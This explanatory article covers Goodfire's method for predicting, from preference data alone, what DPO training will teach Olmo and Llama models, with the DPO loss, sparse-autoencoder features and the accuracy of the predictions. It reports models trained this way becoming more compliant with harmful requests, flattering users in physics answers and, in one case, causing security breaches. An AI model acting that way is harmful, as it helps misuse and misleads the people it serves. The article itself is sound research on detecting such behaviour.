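# How Goodfire used Ai2's open post-training stack to trace unwanted model behavior

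## What did Goodfire do with Ai2's models and data?

Predictive data debugging is a method for working out what a language model will learn from a set of training examples before training the model on them. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, published it in June 2026. The method applies to preference data, which consists of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. Developers use this data late in training to shape how a model answers people, and often find out only afterwards that the model has picked up unwanted habits.

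Goodfire released a research paper and a blog post on 10 and 11 June. Much of the work relied on models and data that Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, had made public. Ai2 (2026) published its own account of the work on 9 September. According to that account, Goodfire predicted how a model's behavior would change before a full training run. The researchers also traced a loss of safety, which made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, to individual training examples. They tested changes to the training that were meant to reduce this loss while keeping the model's other gains.

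These claims need different kinds of evidence. A prediction counts only if it is made from the data alone and then matches the behavior of a model trained on that data. Tracing is harder to establish, because it requires showing that particular examples caused a bad behavior, not just that they resemble it. Ai2 describes the tracing result both ways. Near the top of its post, it says Goodfire traced the regression to individual examples, but further down it says Goodfire traced "part of the regression" and could identify examples "associated with" the increased compliance. A fair test of the fixes has to include harmless requests and general ability, because a model that refuses everything will also refuse harmful requests.

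Goodfire made stronger claims about the fixes than Ai2 did. In its June blog post, *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company wrote that training on the debugged data improves both safety and performance.

### The two organizations

Ai2 is a nonprofit research institute that promotes itself mainly on openness. Many developers who publish a model release only its weights, the numbers that make up the finished network. In *Olmo 3*, the 20 November 2025 announcement of its current model family, Ai2 also offered the training data, the code and the saved intermediate versions, a package it calls the model flow. Ai2 likes to show outsiders using these materials, as it does in the Goodfire piece. Nineteen days before that piece, it published *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, about researchers who traced a model's social reasoning back to its training data. On 30 November 2026, Ai2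 announced a further week of fully open releases.

Goodfire is a startup backed by Anthropic. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how their own AI had caused security breaches. Goodfire is building its data-debugging techniques into Silico, a commercial platform for designing models, and ended its June post by inviting readers to sign up for early access.

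Neither Goodfire nor Ai2 is a neutral source, and the two researchers Ai2 quoted, Leon Bergen and Ekdeep Singh Lubana, both co-wrote the paper. I still wouldn't dismiss the results, because anyone with enough computing power can download the same data and rerun the training. Goodfire also reported behaviors that its fixes failed to remove, which it would have left out of a pure sales pitch.

### How Ai2 trains Olmo 3 Instruct

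Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and in several variants. The relevant variant here is Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly instead of first writing a long chain of reasoning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 makes it in stages. Each stage starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, that the previous stage produced.

| Stage | What the model trains on | Amount for the 7B model |
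|---|---|---|
| Base model | General text, then selected math, code and question-answering data, then long documents | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then 150 billion more |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for reasoning | Example answers with long reasoning | 45.4 billion tokens |
| SFT for Instruct | Example answers without the reasoning | 3.4 billion tokens |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Preference pairs | 259,922 pairs |
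| Reinforcement learning | Prompts whose answers a program or another model can score | 171,950 prompts |

A token is a word or a piece of one. The base model has learned to do little besides continue text. SFT teaches it to answer questions by training it to imitate example answers. Starting from the reasoning model helped, even though the resulting model is not supposed to reason at length. In a test on an intermediate 7B checkpoint, it raised the average benchmark score from 44.5 to 47.8, and Ettinger and colleagues found no leftover reasoning traces in the answers.

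DPO then changes the model a good deal. The 7B model's score rose from 65.1 after SFT to 79.6 after DPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 51.0 to 69.3 on BigBenchHard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges chat answers, roughly doubled from 21.8 to 43.3, but its score on one of the coding benchmarks fell from 20.0 to 18.8. A fix has to preserve gains of this kind, which Goodfire measured with 17 tasks from OLMES, Ai2's open evaluation suite.

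Goodfire's fixes alter only the DPO stage. The researchers took a model that had been through SFT, ran DPO with and without a fix, and compared the results. In one set of tests they planted a behavior, and there they also rewrote about 5% of the SFT answers because DPO alone did not instill the behavior well enough. They did not run the reinforcement learning that follows in Ai2's sequence, so their findings describe Olmo 3 Instruct one stage before completion, and later training could strengthen or weaken any of the behaviors. Goodfire's June post opens with a promise to predict what reinforcement learning ("RL") will amplify, but the experiments behind that promise used DPO.

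The study also includes models other than Olmo. Goodfire trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Ai2's data, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the preference data from Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 project. Readers of Ai2's September post could easily think the whole study was about Olmo.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, the better one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The labels don't include the reason for the preference. For example, if the prompt asks how long to boil an egg, the chosen response might be "About seven minutes for a soft yolk and ten for a firm one. Put the egg in cold water afterwards so that it stops cooking." The rejected response might be "Boil it until it is done."

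In an older way of using such pairs, developers first train a separate network, the reward model, to score chosen responses higher than rejected ones. They then use reinforcement learning to push the language model toward high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary.

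Their argument starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a common assumption about comparisons. Under it, the probability that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. The other ingredient is a known result about the language model that strikes the best possible balance between reward and drift. For that model, one can write the reward of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ in terms of the model's own probabilities:

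$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is expensive to compute, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could possibly give. But it depends on the prompt alone. The two responses in a pair share a prompt, so the term cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other, and what remains is a loss that one can calculate directly from the language model:

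$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

with

$$\ell(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to response $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a frozen reference copy assigns to it. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the reference is the SFT checkpoint, which is also where DPO starts. $\ell(y)$ is called the log-ratio because a difference of two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. It measures how much training has raised or lowered a response's probability relative to the reference. $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0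 to 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. The loss falls when the chosen response's log-ratio rises relative to the rejected one's.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on this family of methods, describes the remaining symbol, $\beta$, as the balance between putting the two responses in the right order and staying close to the reference. The book also explains that the language model doubles as a reward model in DPO, contrary to the common claim that DPO does without one. The reward that the model implicitly gives to a response is $\beta$ times the log-ratio.

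Training proceeds by small steps that reduce the loss, and the formula for a step shows how much each pair counts. Rafailov and colleagues found that every pair pushes the probability of its chosen response up and that of its rejected response down, with a weight of

$$\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)$$

where $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward. At the outset the model and the reference are identical, both rewards are zero, and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Now take $\beta = 1$ and suppose that training has doubled the probability of one pair's chosen response and halved that of the rejected response. The difference in reward is then $\log 4$, and the weight falls to 0.2. If training on other pairs had instead pushed this pair the wrong way by the same amount, its weight would have risen to 0.8. The model thus spends less effort on pairs it has already absorbed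 and more on those it still gets wrong. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the model could degenerate.

A pair is "already absorbed" once training has widened the gap between the chosen and rejected responses enough relative to the reference model. The implicit reward measures this change from the reference, not which response is more likely in absolute terms. A pair whose chosen response was already more likely before DPO therefore still starts with a weight of 0.5, and it keeps pushing the model toward that response until the gap has widened enough.

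Ettinger and colleagues at Ai2 used a variant of this loss that divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so without this division, long responses tend to produce larger numbers than short ones. They set $\beta$ to 5 and trained the model on each pair once.

### Lessons that nobody intended

The loss contains the probabilities of two pieces of text and a label, but no term for helpfulness, accuracy or safety. In the egg example, the chosen response presumably won because it gives actual times, but it is also longer, contains numbers, and offers unrequested advice. A training step makes all of these properties more likely at once. One pair has little effect, but if the chosen responses in a hundred thousand pairs share some property, the model can fit the labels partly by acquiring that property, whether or not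 anybody cares about it.

The way Ai2 built its preference pairs makes this a practical concern. Dolci, its open post-training data, takes the prompts for these pairs from many sources. Roughly 42,000 prompts concern coding, and about 27,000, a tenth of the total, come from safety datasets. For many pairs, Ai2 had a large model, Qwen3 32B, write the chosen response and a very small one, Qwen3 0.6B, write the rejected one, and no person or program compared the two. The theory was that a model would learn from the difference in quality. For other pairs, GPT-4.1 judged the responses. Another 10,000 pairs cover conversations of several turns.

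The theory has good evidence behind it. Training Ai2's reasoning model further to imitate Qwen3 32B made it worse, but Qwen3 32B's responses became useful once Ai2 paired them with bad ones from a small model. Before any preference training, the average benchmark score was 51.9. Ai2's first attempt at pairs judged by GPT-4.1 gave 55.4, and adding responses from weaker models and always using the worst response as the rejected one raised this to 57.4. Combining the judged pairs with the pairs from large and small models gave 60.4. But if a model learns from the contrast between two responses, it learns from every difference between them. Large and small models differ in many ways besides quality, and apart from some filtering, Ai2 chose which of their responses to prefer solely by which model wrote them.

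Length is the clearest case, and Ettinger and colleagues noticed it themselves. Large models write longer answers than small ones, and language models used as judges tend to favor longer answers. The chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the large-versus-small pairs. Models that train on such data become wordy. Ai2 therefore filtered the chat and multi-turn parts of the dataset so that the two responses differed by no more than 100 tokens. This lowered scores somewhat on math benchmarks, where long answers help, but Ai2's own testers almost always preferred the terser model, and it performed better after reinforcement learning.

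Ai2 could do this because length is easy to count and developers already know that people complain about wordiness. Other unintended behaviors are harder to spot. Goodfire listed emojis, flattery and made-up links among the things that training can reward by accident. Developers can't always detect these from the finished model's scores either. During DPO, Ai2's overall safety score rose slightly for the 7B model, from 89.5 to 89.9, but fell from 92.1 to 88.9 for the 32B model. From a drop of that size, a developer can infer little more than that something went wrong somewhere in 259,922 pairs.

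Goodfire compares a preference dataset to a program that nobody can read. The comparison is apt up to a point, but nobody chose most of the dataset's lessons the way a programmer chooses each instruction. The effect of a preference pair also depends on all the other pairs and on what the model had already learned.

### Activations, directions and features

Goodfire used the model's internal representation of the text to look for differences that are harder to count than tokens.

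A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B each list has 4,096 entries, so one can picture it as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in this space.

To find a vector for refusal, for example, one can average the model's activations over a batch of responses that decline a request, then subtract the average over responses that comply. The resulting vector points from compliance toward refusal. A new response's position along the vector gives a score for how much it resembles a refusal. Researchers can also make the model more likely to refuse by adding the vector to its activations while it is running, a technique called steering. But if the refusals in the batch also happen to be shorter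 or more polite than the other responses, the vector will point partly toward brevity or politeness.

Unlike a direction of this kind, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require anyone to name the concept in advance. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the language model's activations from a large set of units, only a few of which can be active at a time. Goodfire's SAE has about 65,000 units and uses around 128 of them per token. This limit tends to make each unit specialize, and many respond to something a person can recognize, such as religious scripture or the stock phrases of a refusal. The units are called features and come without labels, so Goodfire had a language model read passages on which a feature was active and write a short description, an informed guess at what the feature responds to.

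A feature can be narrower than the concept a developer cares about. For example, bold text might have one feature for web-style formatting and another for scientific typesetting, and a developer would need both to tell whether training encourages bold text. Goodfire therefore grouped features that tend to be active together into clusters and treated each cluster as one broader concept. It could then check, for any preference pair, which clusters were more active on the chosen response and which on the rejected one.

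## How can a dataset show what it will teach before training?

A language model produces activations for any text it processes, including responses it has not yet trained on, and Goodfire's predictions depend on this. The researchers took a model that had been through SFT but not DPO, ran every preference pair through it without changing its parameters, and recorded which SAE features were active on the chosen response and which on the rejected one. If features for refusing are active mainly on rejected responses, the researchers predict that DPO will make the model refuse less.

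A model trained with DPO can fit the preference labels by acquiring whatever regularly separates chosen from rejected responses, so those differences suggest what a dataset will teach. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Goodfire's paper on the method, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) treat the reward in preference training as a sum of contributions from many concepts, some that the developers wanted and others that happen to accompany them. On this view, how much a concept differs between the chosen and rejected responses matters more than how common it is. For example, training would strongly encourage bold text if only the chosen responses used it, but would do little to encourage it if every response did.

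A difference like this only suggests what the model will learn. The model may pick up some differences more easily than others, and when two concepts always appear together in the data, nobody can tell from the labels alone which one it will learn. Bhalla and colleagues therefore also trained the model and compared the results with their predictions. The better of their two pipelines had an R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit.

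The SAE supplies the list of concepts to check. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, a post about using SAEs to study text, likens features to tags on each text and notes that a large dictionary of them provides many hypotheses. *Where do LLM values come from?*, a study of how Olmo's values change during post-training, cites Goodfire's work as a good example of predicting the effects of post-training. It contrasts this work with another recent method, which requires researchers to know in advance what type of behavior to test for.

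Bhalla and colleagues built two pipelines. The feature-conditioned pipeline starts from a concept in the responses and finds the parts of the dataset where the labels favor or disfavor it. The prompt-conditioned pipeline starts from a kind of prompt and finds the response concepts that the labels favor for such prompts.

### The sparse autoencoder

Both pipelines ran on Llama 3.1 8B after SFT on Ai2's data. According to the paper's appendix, the SAE reads activations from layer 20 of the model's 32. It trained for two passes on 750 million tokens, 60% from the Pile, a large collection of general text, and 40% from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. According to the main text, however, the SAE reads layer 24 and trained on LMSYS conversations and FineWeb, a collection of web pages.

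Bhalla and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have trained two SAEs, or one of the descriptions may be out of date. The logic of the method is the same either way, but the layer and the training text both influence which features an SAE finds, so anyone who wants to reproduce the exact clusters would need to know which layer and text were used.

According to the appendix, the SAE captures 86% of the variance in the model's activations on the LMSYS conversations, 84% on the Pile, and 83% on the Dolci preference data, which it wasn't trained on. Its features therefore seem to carry over to Dolci fairly well. But the SAE misses about a sixth of the variance, and neither pipeline can detect a concept that lies in the missing part.

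### Scoring one preference pair

The feature-conditioned pipeline begins by grouping features into clusters. For this step Bhalla and colleagues went back to the text on which they had trained the SAE and noted, for each sample and each feature, whether the feature was active. They then calculated the mutual information of every two features $g$ and $h$:

$$I_{gh} = \sum_{a=0}^{1}\,\sum_{b=0}^{1} P_{ab}\,\log\frac{P_{ab}}{P^{g}_{a}\,P^{h}_{b}}$$

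Here $a$ and $b$ are the states of $g$ and $h$, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive. $P_{ab}$ is the share of samples with that combination, while $P^{g}_{a}$ and $P^{h}_{b}$ are the shares with each state taken alone. If the features are unrelated, $P_{ab}$ equals $P^{g}_{a}\,P^{h}_{b}$, so every logarithm is zero and the sum is too. The more one can infer about one feature from the other, the higher the value. Bhalla and colleagues adjusted this value for how variable each feature is, linked the top 1% of feature pairs into a network, and used the Leiden algorithm to find densely connected groups. After they dropped groups of fewer than four features, 814 clusters remained. Dolci was not part of the text, so its labels did not influence the clusters.

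Next comes the preference data. Bhalla and colleagues kept the pairs in which neither response was empty, which left 259,842, only 80 fewer than the full dataset. For each response they calculated every feature's firing frequency, the share of the response's tokens on which the feature is active. A feature counts as active in the response if this share is above 1%. The score of pair $i$ on feature cluster $m$ is then

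$$u_{i,m} = \frac{1}{t_m}\sum_{g \in T_m}\Big(\mathbf{1}\{c_{i,g} > 0.01\} - \mathbf{1}\{r_{i,g} > 0.01\}\Big)$$

where $T_m$ is the set of features in the cluster, $t_m$ is their number, and $c_{i,g}$ and $r_{i,g}$ are the firing frequencies of feature $g$ in the chosen and rejected responses. The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. A feature that is active only in the chosen response adds 1 to the sum, and one that is active only in the rejected response subtracts 1. A feature that is active in both, or in neither, adds nothing. The score always lies between −1 and 1.

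In an invented example, a feature cluster for refusal has 10 features, and the prompt asks for a story in which a character explains how to pick a lock. The chosen response writes the story, and 1 of the 10 features is active in it, perhaps because of a short warning at the start. The rejected response declines, and 6 features are active in it, including the one active in the chosen response. That shared feature cancels out, which leaves 5 features active only in the rejected response, so the score is −5/10, or −0.5.

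This measure is deliberately crude, since a feature that is active on 2% of one response and 60% of the other also cancels out. Bhalla and colleagues considered adding up the differences in firing frequency instead, but large clusters and very common features would dominate the results, and stray activity on a token or two would add noise. They used the finer measure to inspect individual pairs but not in the tests.

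The threshold also requires more active tokens in longer responses. A feature counts if it is active on just one token in a response of fewer than 100 tokens, but it needs 11 in a response of 1,000. A one-line refusal will therefore easily count as a refusal, while a long answer that opens with the same line and then complies may not. That is arguably right for predicting whether a model will comply, but it would work poorly for finding out whether training adds or removes brief warnings.

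### Grouping the pairs without the labels

Averaging these scores over the whole dataset would hide most of the interesting patterns. For example, the labels might favor refusals in pairs about weapons but disfavor them in pairs about fiction. Bhalla and colleagues therefore sorted the pairs into data clusters, which are groups of pairs whose responses contain similar concepts. They had to keep the labels from influencing the sorting.

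If the researchers had grouped the pairs by their signed scores, they would have put together all the pairs in which the rejected response refuses and the chosen one complies. A test of this group would then have shown that its labels disfavor refusal, even if the labels had been random, because they would have selected the pairs for that property.

They avoided this circularity by ignoring which response was which. For each pair and feature cluster, they added the firing frequencies in the two responses instead of subtracting them:

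$$s_{i,m} = \sum_{g \in T_m}\big(c_{i,g} + r_{i,g}\big)$$

Swapping the labels of a pair leaves this number unchanged. Suppose two pairs both concern graphic violence, and in each pair one response refuses and the other complies. The chosen response is the refusal in one pair and the compliant response in the other. The pairs' signed scores point in opposite directions, but their activity is similar, so they can land in the same data cluster. Researchers can then check whether the labels in that cluster lean toward refusal or away from it.

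Each pair now has a list of 814 activity values. Bhalla and colleagues set aside the 5% of pairs with the least activity (12,993 pairs) because they had too little to compare reliably. They scaled the lists of the remaining 246,849 pairs to the same overall magnitude, so that only the proportions between concepts mattered. They then divided the pairs into 512 data clusters using k-means, a standard method that assigns each pair to the most similar of 512 centers, moves each center to the average of its pairs, and repeats. The data clusters ranged from 28 to 2,025 pairs, with a median of 401.

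### Comparing a data cluster with the rest

For every combination of a data cluster $k$ and a feature cluster $m$, Bhalla and colleagues averaged the signed scores inside the data cluster and subtracted the average over all the other active pairs:

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \bar{u}^{\,\text{in}}_{k,m} - \bar{u}^{\,\text{out}}_{k,m}$$

To continue the invented example, suppose the lock-picking story belongs to a data cluster of 400 pairs about crime fiction. On the refusal features, 240 pairs score −0.5, 100 score 0, and 60 score +0.4, for an average of −0.24. If the average outside the data cluster is +0.01, then $\Delta$ is −0.25. The labels count against refusal much more in crime fiction than elsewhere, so a developer should expect DPO to make the model more likely to write such stories.

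Bhalla and colleagues subtract the outside average because features may be more active on one side across the whole dataset for reasons unrelated to the topic. If chosen responses are generally longer, for instance, many features may be active on the chosen side whatever the topic. However, the subtraction would also hide a concept that the labels favored equally everywhere. Its $\Delta$ would be close to zero in all 512 data clusters, although DPO would presumably teach the model that concept too. Finding such a concept requires comparing its activity on the chosen and rejected sides across the whole dataset. For this purpose, the online explorer that Goodfire published for Dolci gives each feature cluster a badge showing whether its features tend to be active on the chosen side, the rejected side, both or neither.

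Two further numbers put $\Delta$ in proportion. The effect size $d$ is $\Delta$ divided by the typical spread of the scores, and by the usual convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The other is a Welch statistic,

$$z_{k,m} = \frac{\Delta_{k,m}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{in}}^2/n_{\text{in}} + s_{\text{out}}^2/n_{\text{out}}}}$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the scores and $n$ the number of pairs, inside and outside the data cluster. It measures how far the difference stands out from chance variation. In the crime-fiction example, the standard deviation inside the data cluster is about 0.34. If it is 0.2 outside, $d$ is about −1.25 and $z$ about −15.

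A $z$ of −15 would practically rule out chance if the pairs were independent, as the formula assumes, but many pairs in Dolci share a source, a template or a topic. Goodfire warns users of the explorer that the values are inflated and are useful for ranking but not as literal probabilities.

To guard against noise, Bhalla and colleagues split the dataset into even-numbered and odd-numbered rows, recalculated $\Delta$ in each half, and kept a result only if it had the same sign in both. Pure noise would pass this check about half the time, so many of the 416,768 combinations of 814 feature clusters and 512 data clusters could pass by chance. The ranking does more to keep noise out of the top results. By default, the paper ranks results by the smaller of the two half-sample effects in absolute value, so if the crime-fiction cluster had −0.27 in one half and −0.23 in the other, it would rank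 as 0.23. An effect that comes from a few extreme pairs in one half therefore ranks lower.

Near-copies of the same prompt will usually end up in both halves, so the check can't distinguish a broad pattern from one that a single template repeats hundreds of times. This flaw is less serious here than it would be in an opinion survey, because the model will train on these same pairs, near-copies included, whereas a survey aims to generalize to people outside its sample.

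The default filters also require at least 10 features in a feature cluster and at least 25 pairs in a data cluster, though the 25-pair minimum excluded nothing in this run. The explorer's default ranking differs from the paper's. It subtracts the averages for the data cluster and for the feature cluster, leaving the part of the effect specific to their combination. Without this subtraction, a few data clusters whose chosen and rejected responses differ in almost every respect would fill the top of the list.

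### Starting from the prompt

The feature-conditioned pipeline sorts pairs by their responses and does not use the prompts. This is a problem for a behavior like refusal, because "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is the right answer to some prompts and an annoying one to others. What a developer wants to know depends on both the prompt and the label:

| Prompt | Refusal features are more active in | What the model would learn |
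|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Chosen responses | To refuse it, as intended |
| Harmful request | Rejected responses | To comply, which weakens a safeguard |
| Harmless request | Chosen responses | To refuse needlessly |
| Harmless request | Rejected responses | To help, as intended |

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that refusal features have an average score of −0.3 on harmful requests and +0.3 on an equal number of harmless ones. The overall average would be zero, even though the dataset would teach the model the opposite of what its developers want. The data clusters would separate some of these cases, since the response that complies usually reveals the topic. But they wouldn't do so reliably, because two requests can differ in intent but get similar responses.

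Bhalla and colleagues designed the prompt-conditioned pipeline for such cases. They recorded which features were active in each prompt and, separately, how much each feature's activity differed between the chosen and rejected responses. The main text mentions measuring activity only by a feature's highest value anywhere in a text, but the appendix also includes the option of measuring how often the feature fires.

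Bhalla and colleagues then clustered the features twice, producing clusters different from the other pipeline's 814. Prompt clusters group features that tend to be active in the same prompts. Response clusters group features whose chosen-minus-rejected differences rise and fall together from pair to pair. To find them, the researchers left out features that appeared in fewer than 200 pairs, took a sample of 30,000 pairs, compressed each feature's pattern across the sample into 128 numbers, and grouped features with similar patterns. They calculated the final statistics on all the pairs, not just the sample.

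For each prompt cluster, the researchers selected the pairs whose prompts expressed it most strongly, up to a fixed maximum. They scored each pair on each response cluster by putting every feature on a common scale, then averaging the chosen-minus-rejected differences over the cluster's features. As before, they subtracted the average score of the remaining pairs from that of the selected pairs. A large positive result means that the labels favor the response concept more for this kind of prompt than for others.

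Building the response clusters from chosen-minus-rejected differences doesn't introduce the circularity that the other pipeline avoids, because the differences determine only which features are grouped together. The prompt alone determines which pairs enter the test, and since both responses share the same prompt, it contains no information about which one was chosen.

One example in the paper is a cluster of prompts requesting taboo and illicit fiction. Bhalla and colleagues also used this pipeline to find flattering answers to physics questions and a peculiar genre of fan fiction, neither of which a developer would be likely to test for. Such specific clusters are small, often covering about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, and the appendix describes no split-half check for this pipeline. Its predictions also matched the trained model's behavior less closely, with an R² of 0.58.

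### Where a language model comes in

The clusters are only numbered groups at this point, so Bhalla and colleagues had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, describe what is in them. For each data cluster in the feature-conditioned pipeline, they gave the model the 30 prompts closest to the center and 20 more chosen at random, each cut to its last 600 characters. The model returned a title, a description and keywords.

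These labels do not enter the clustering or the statistics, so a mistaken label can't change any $\Delta$ or ranking position. It can still cause a developer to miss a real effect, because someone scanning a long list of results will open the ones with alarming labels. The labels also describe the prompts, while the clusters group pairs by their responses, so a label can be right about the topic but omit what the responses have in common. The researchers also read examples from the clusters instead of relying on the labels alone.

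### Why not use embeddings, or have a language model read the data?

Text embeddings are a more obvious way to study a large collection of text than SAE features, but Goodfire argued against them in its June post. An embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text, and researchers often sort documents by grouping similar vectors. Goodfire objects that the vector combines every aspect of the text. The vectors for a polite refusal to explain explosives and a polite refusal to give tax advice may be far apart because their topics differ, whereas SAE features would show the refusal in both.

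That is a fair criticism of clustering by embeddings, but researchers can also break embeddings into separate concepts. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* describes applying SAEs to the embeddings of responses and selecting the concepts that predict which response people prefer. In six widely used preference datasets, five to ten concepts accounted for much of the preference signal. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), by Rajiv Movva and colleagues, also uses SAE features to describe preference data. After they relabeled the harmful examples in Arena, a dataset of people's votes between chatbot answers, safety improved by 37% without reducing general performance. Bhalla and colleagues cite this work as similar to their own, but say they went further by testing their hypotheses in a post-training run of realistic scale.

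Goodfire directly measures how the chosen and rejected responses differ in the features of the model before DPO. The researchers could find out whether the model would learn those differences only by training it, so Goodfire claimed too much when it argued that a language model reading the data "has to guess what will be learned, whereas we can measure it directly." The researchers also need a language model to describe what they have found.

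The more modest version of the argument is plausible. The features come from the model about to be trained, so they reflect distinctions it already makes. A different model might lack some of these distinctions or make others that Llama does not. A language model that reads one pair at a time is also unlikely to detect a slight tendency across thousands of pairs, though a researcher could ask it to tag each pair and then count the tags.

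Bhalla and colleagues did not test either alternative. They could have also made predictions from embeddings and from a language model's tags, then checked all three sets against the behavior of the same trained model. Without that comparison, their results show that the SAE method can predict a good deal, but not that it predicts more than simpler methods would.

The closest evidence comes from an earlier Goodfire study, *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, who is also an author of the later paper, examined an older Ai2 model, OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model complied with certain harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit. The researchers ranked the 378,000 training pairs in three ways: with a direction in the model's activations, GPT-5 mini as a judge of how toxic each response was, and a method based on training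 gradients. Then they removed the top-ranked pairs and trained again. The activation method worked best when they removed 30,000 pairs, reducing the harmful behavior by 63%, but the other two methods did better when they removed the fewest pairs.

The activation method was also cheaper, at about $30 against $500 for the language-model judge, though a developer could easily afford $500 to have the whole dataset read. But Xiao and Aranguri were studying a behavior they already knew about. They built their direction from the model's responses after DPO, and nobody has those responses before training. They also asked the judge only about toxicity, not about what the model would learn from each pair.

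## How accurate were the predictions?

To check their predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on Ai2's preference pairs. They sampled the model's responses to Dolci prompts before and after training, ran the SAE on both sets, and measured how much more or less active each feature cluster had become. If the labels favor bold text, for example, the features for bold text should be more active in the trained model's responses.

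The R² between predicted and observed changes was 0.9 for the feature-conditioned pipeline and 0.58 for the prompt-conditioned pipeline. The higher figure is impressive for a prediction made from data alone, but it does not mean that nine out of ten predicted behaviors appeared.

### What R² measures

Suppose one plots each feature cluster as a point, with its predicted change on the horizontal axis and its observed change on the vertical axis, and draws the straight line that fits the points best. Then

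$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (o_m - \hat{o}_m)^2}{\sum_m (o_m - \bar{o})^2}$$

where $o_m$ is the observed change in cluster $m$, $\hat{o}_m$ is the height of the line at that cluster's predicted change, and $\bar{o}$ is the average observed change. The fraction compares the line's squared errors with those one would make by guessing the average for every cluster. At an R² of 0.9 the line's errors are a tenth as large, and at 0.58 they are 42% as large. For a straight line, R² is also the square of the correlation, so the two results correspond to correlations of about 0.95 and 0.76.

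A high R² shows only that the predictions got the relative sizes of the changes right, because the line can have any slope. If every concept changed by a tenth of the predicted amount, R² would still be 1. A developer could learn from such a prediction that emojis will increase more than tables, but not whether the share of answers with emojis will rise from 5% to 10% or to 50%.

A few large changes can also largely determine R². If there were 100 feature clusters, the predicted and observed changes could be small and unrelated to each other in 95 of them, while the other five changed by 20 times the typical small amount, exactly as predicted. R² would be about 0.9, even though the predictions were useless for 95 clusters. The developer would still have learned about the five biggest changes, which may be the ones users notice, but a small change can matter a great deal if the behavior is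 dangerous.

The clusters aren't independent either. The R² of 0.9 seems to be based on each feature cluster's overall lean in the dataset, without the subtraction that keeps general differences such as length out of Δ. If the model learned to write longer answers, dozens of clusters could shift in the predicted direction, and that one change would count as dozens of correct predictions. A prediction based on length alone would have shown how much of the fit comes from length, but the paper's main text doesn't include one.

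### Why the prompt-conditioned pipeline did worse

The prompt-conditioned pipeline has a harder task because it must predict how responses will change for one kind of prompt, such as speculative physics questions, rather than across the whole dataset. Bhalla and colleagues consider its lower R² unsurprising because many prompt clusters make up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model's behavior noticeably.

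That explanation is plausible, but a small prompt cluster also supplies few prompts on which to measure the change, so the measurement will be noisy even if the model did learn the lesson. If the model doesn't learn from such small clusters, many of the pipeline's warnings are false alarms that a developer can safely ignore, but if the measurements are just noisy, the warnings may be right. Sampling many more responses per prompt would help to distinguish the two explanations, because it would reduce the noise without changing what the model had learned.

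### False alarms and misses

The method can predict a behavior that the trained model doesn't acquire (a false alarm) or fail to predict one that it does (a miss). Both errors would lower R² because their clusters would lie far from the line, but Bhalla and colleagues don't report in the main text how many of either occurred. A developer who receives 50 warnings therefore can't tell from the paper whether to expect 15 or 45 of them to come true.

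The researchers tested a handful of named behaviors. As predicted, the trained model refused harmful requests less often, and four narrower behaviors, including flattery in answers about physics, increased. But the researchers describe the examples they present as "some of the most interesting and egregious results", so these five correct predictions don't show how often a predicted change failed to appear.

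To count false alarms, the researchers would have to list the predicted behaviors before training, set a threshold for what counts as a change, and test every behavior on prompts from outside the dataset. Misses are harder to count because someone has to find them first. People or a language model could compare answers from before and after DPO without seeing the list, and the researchers could then check which of the differences found were on it.

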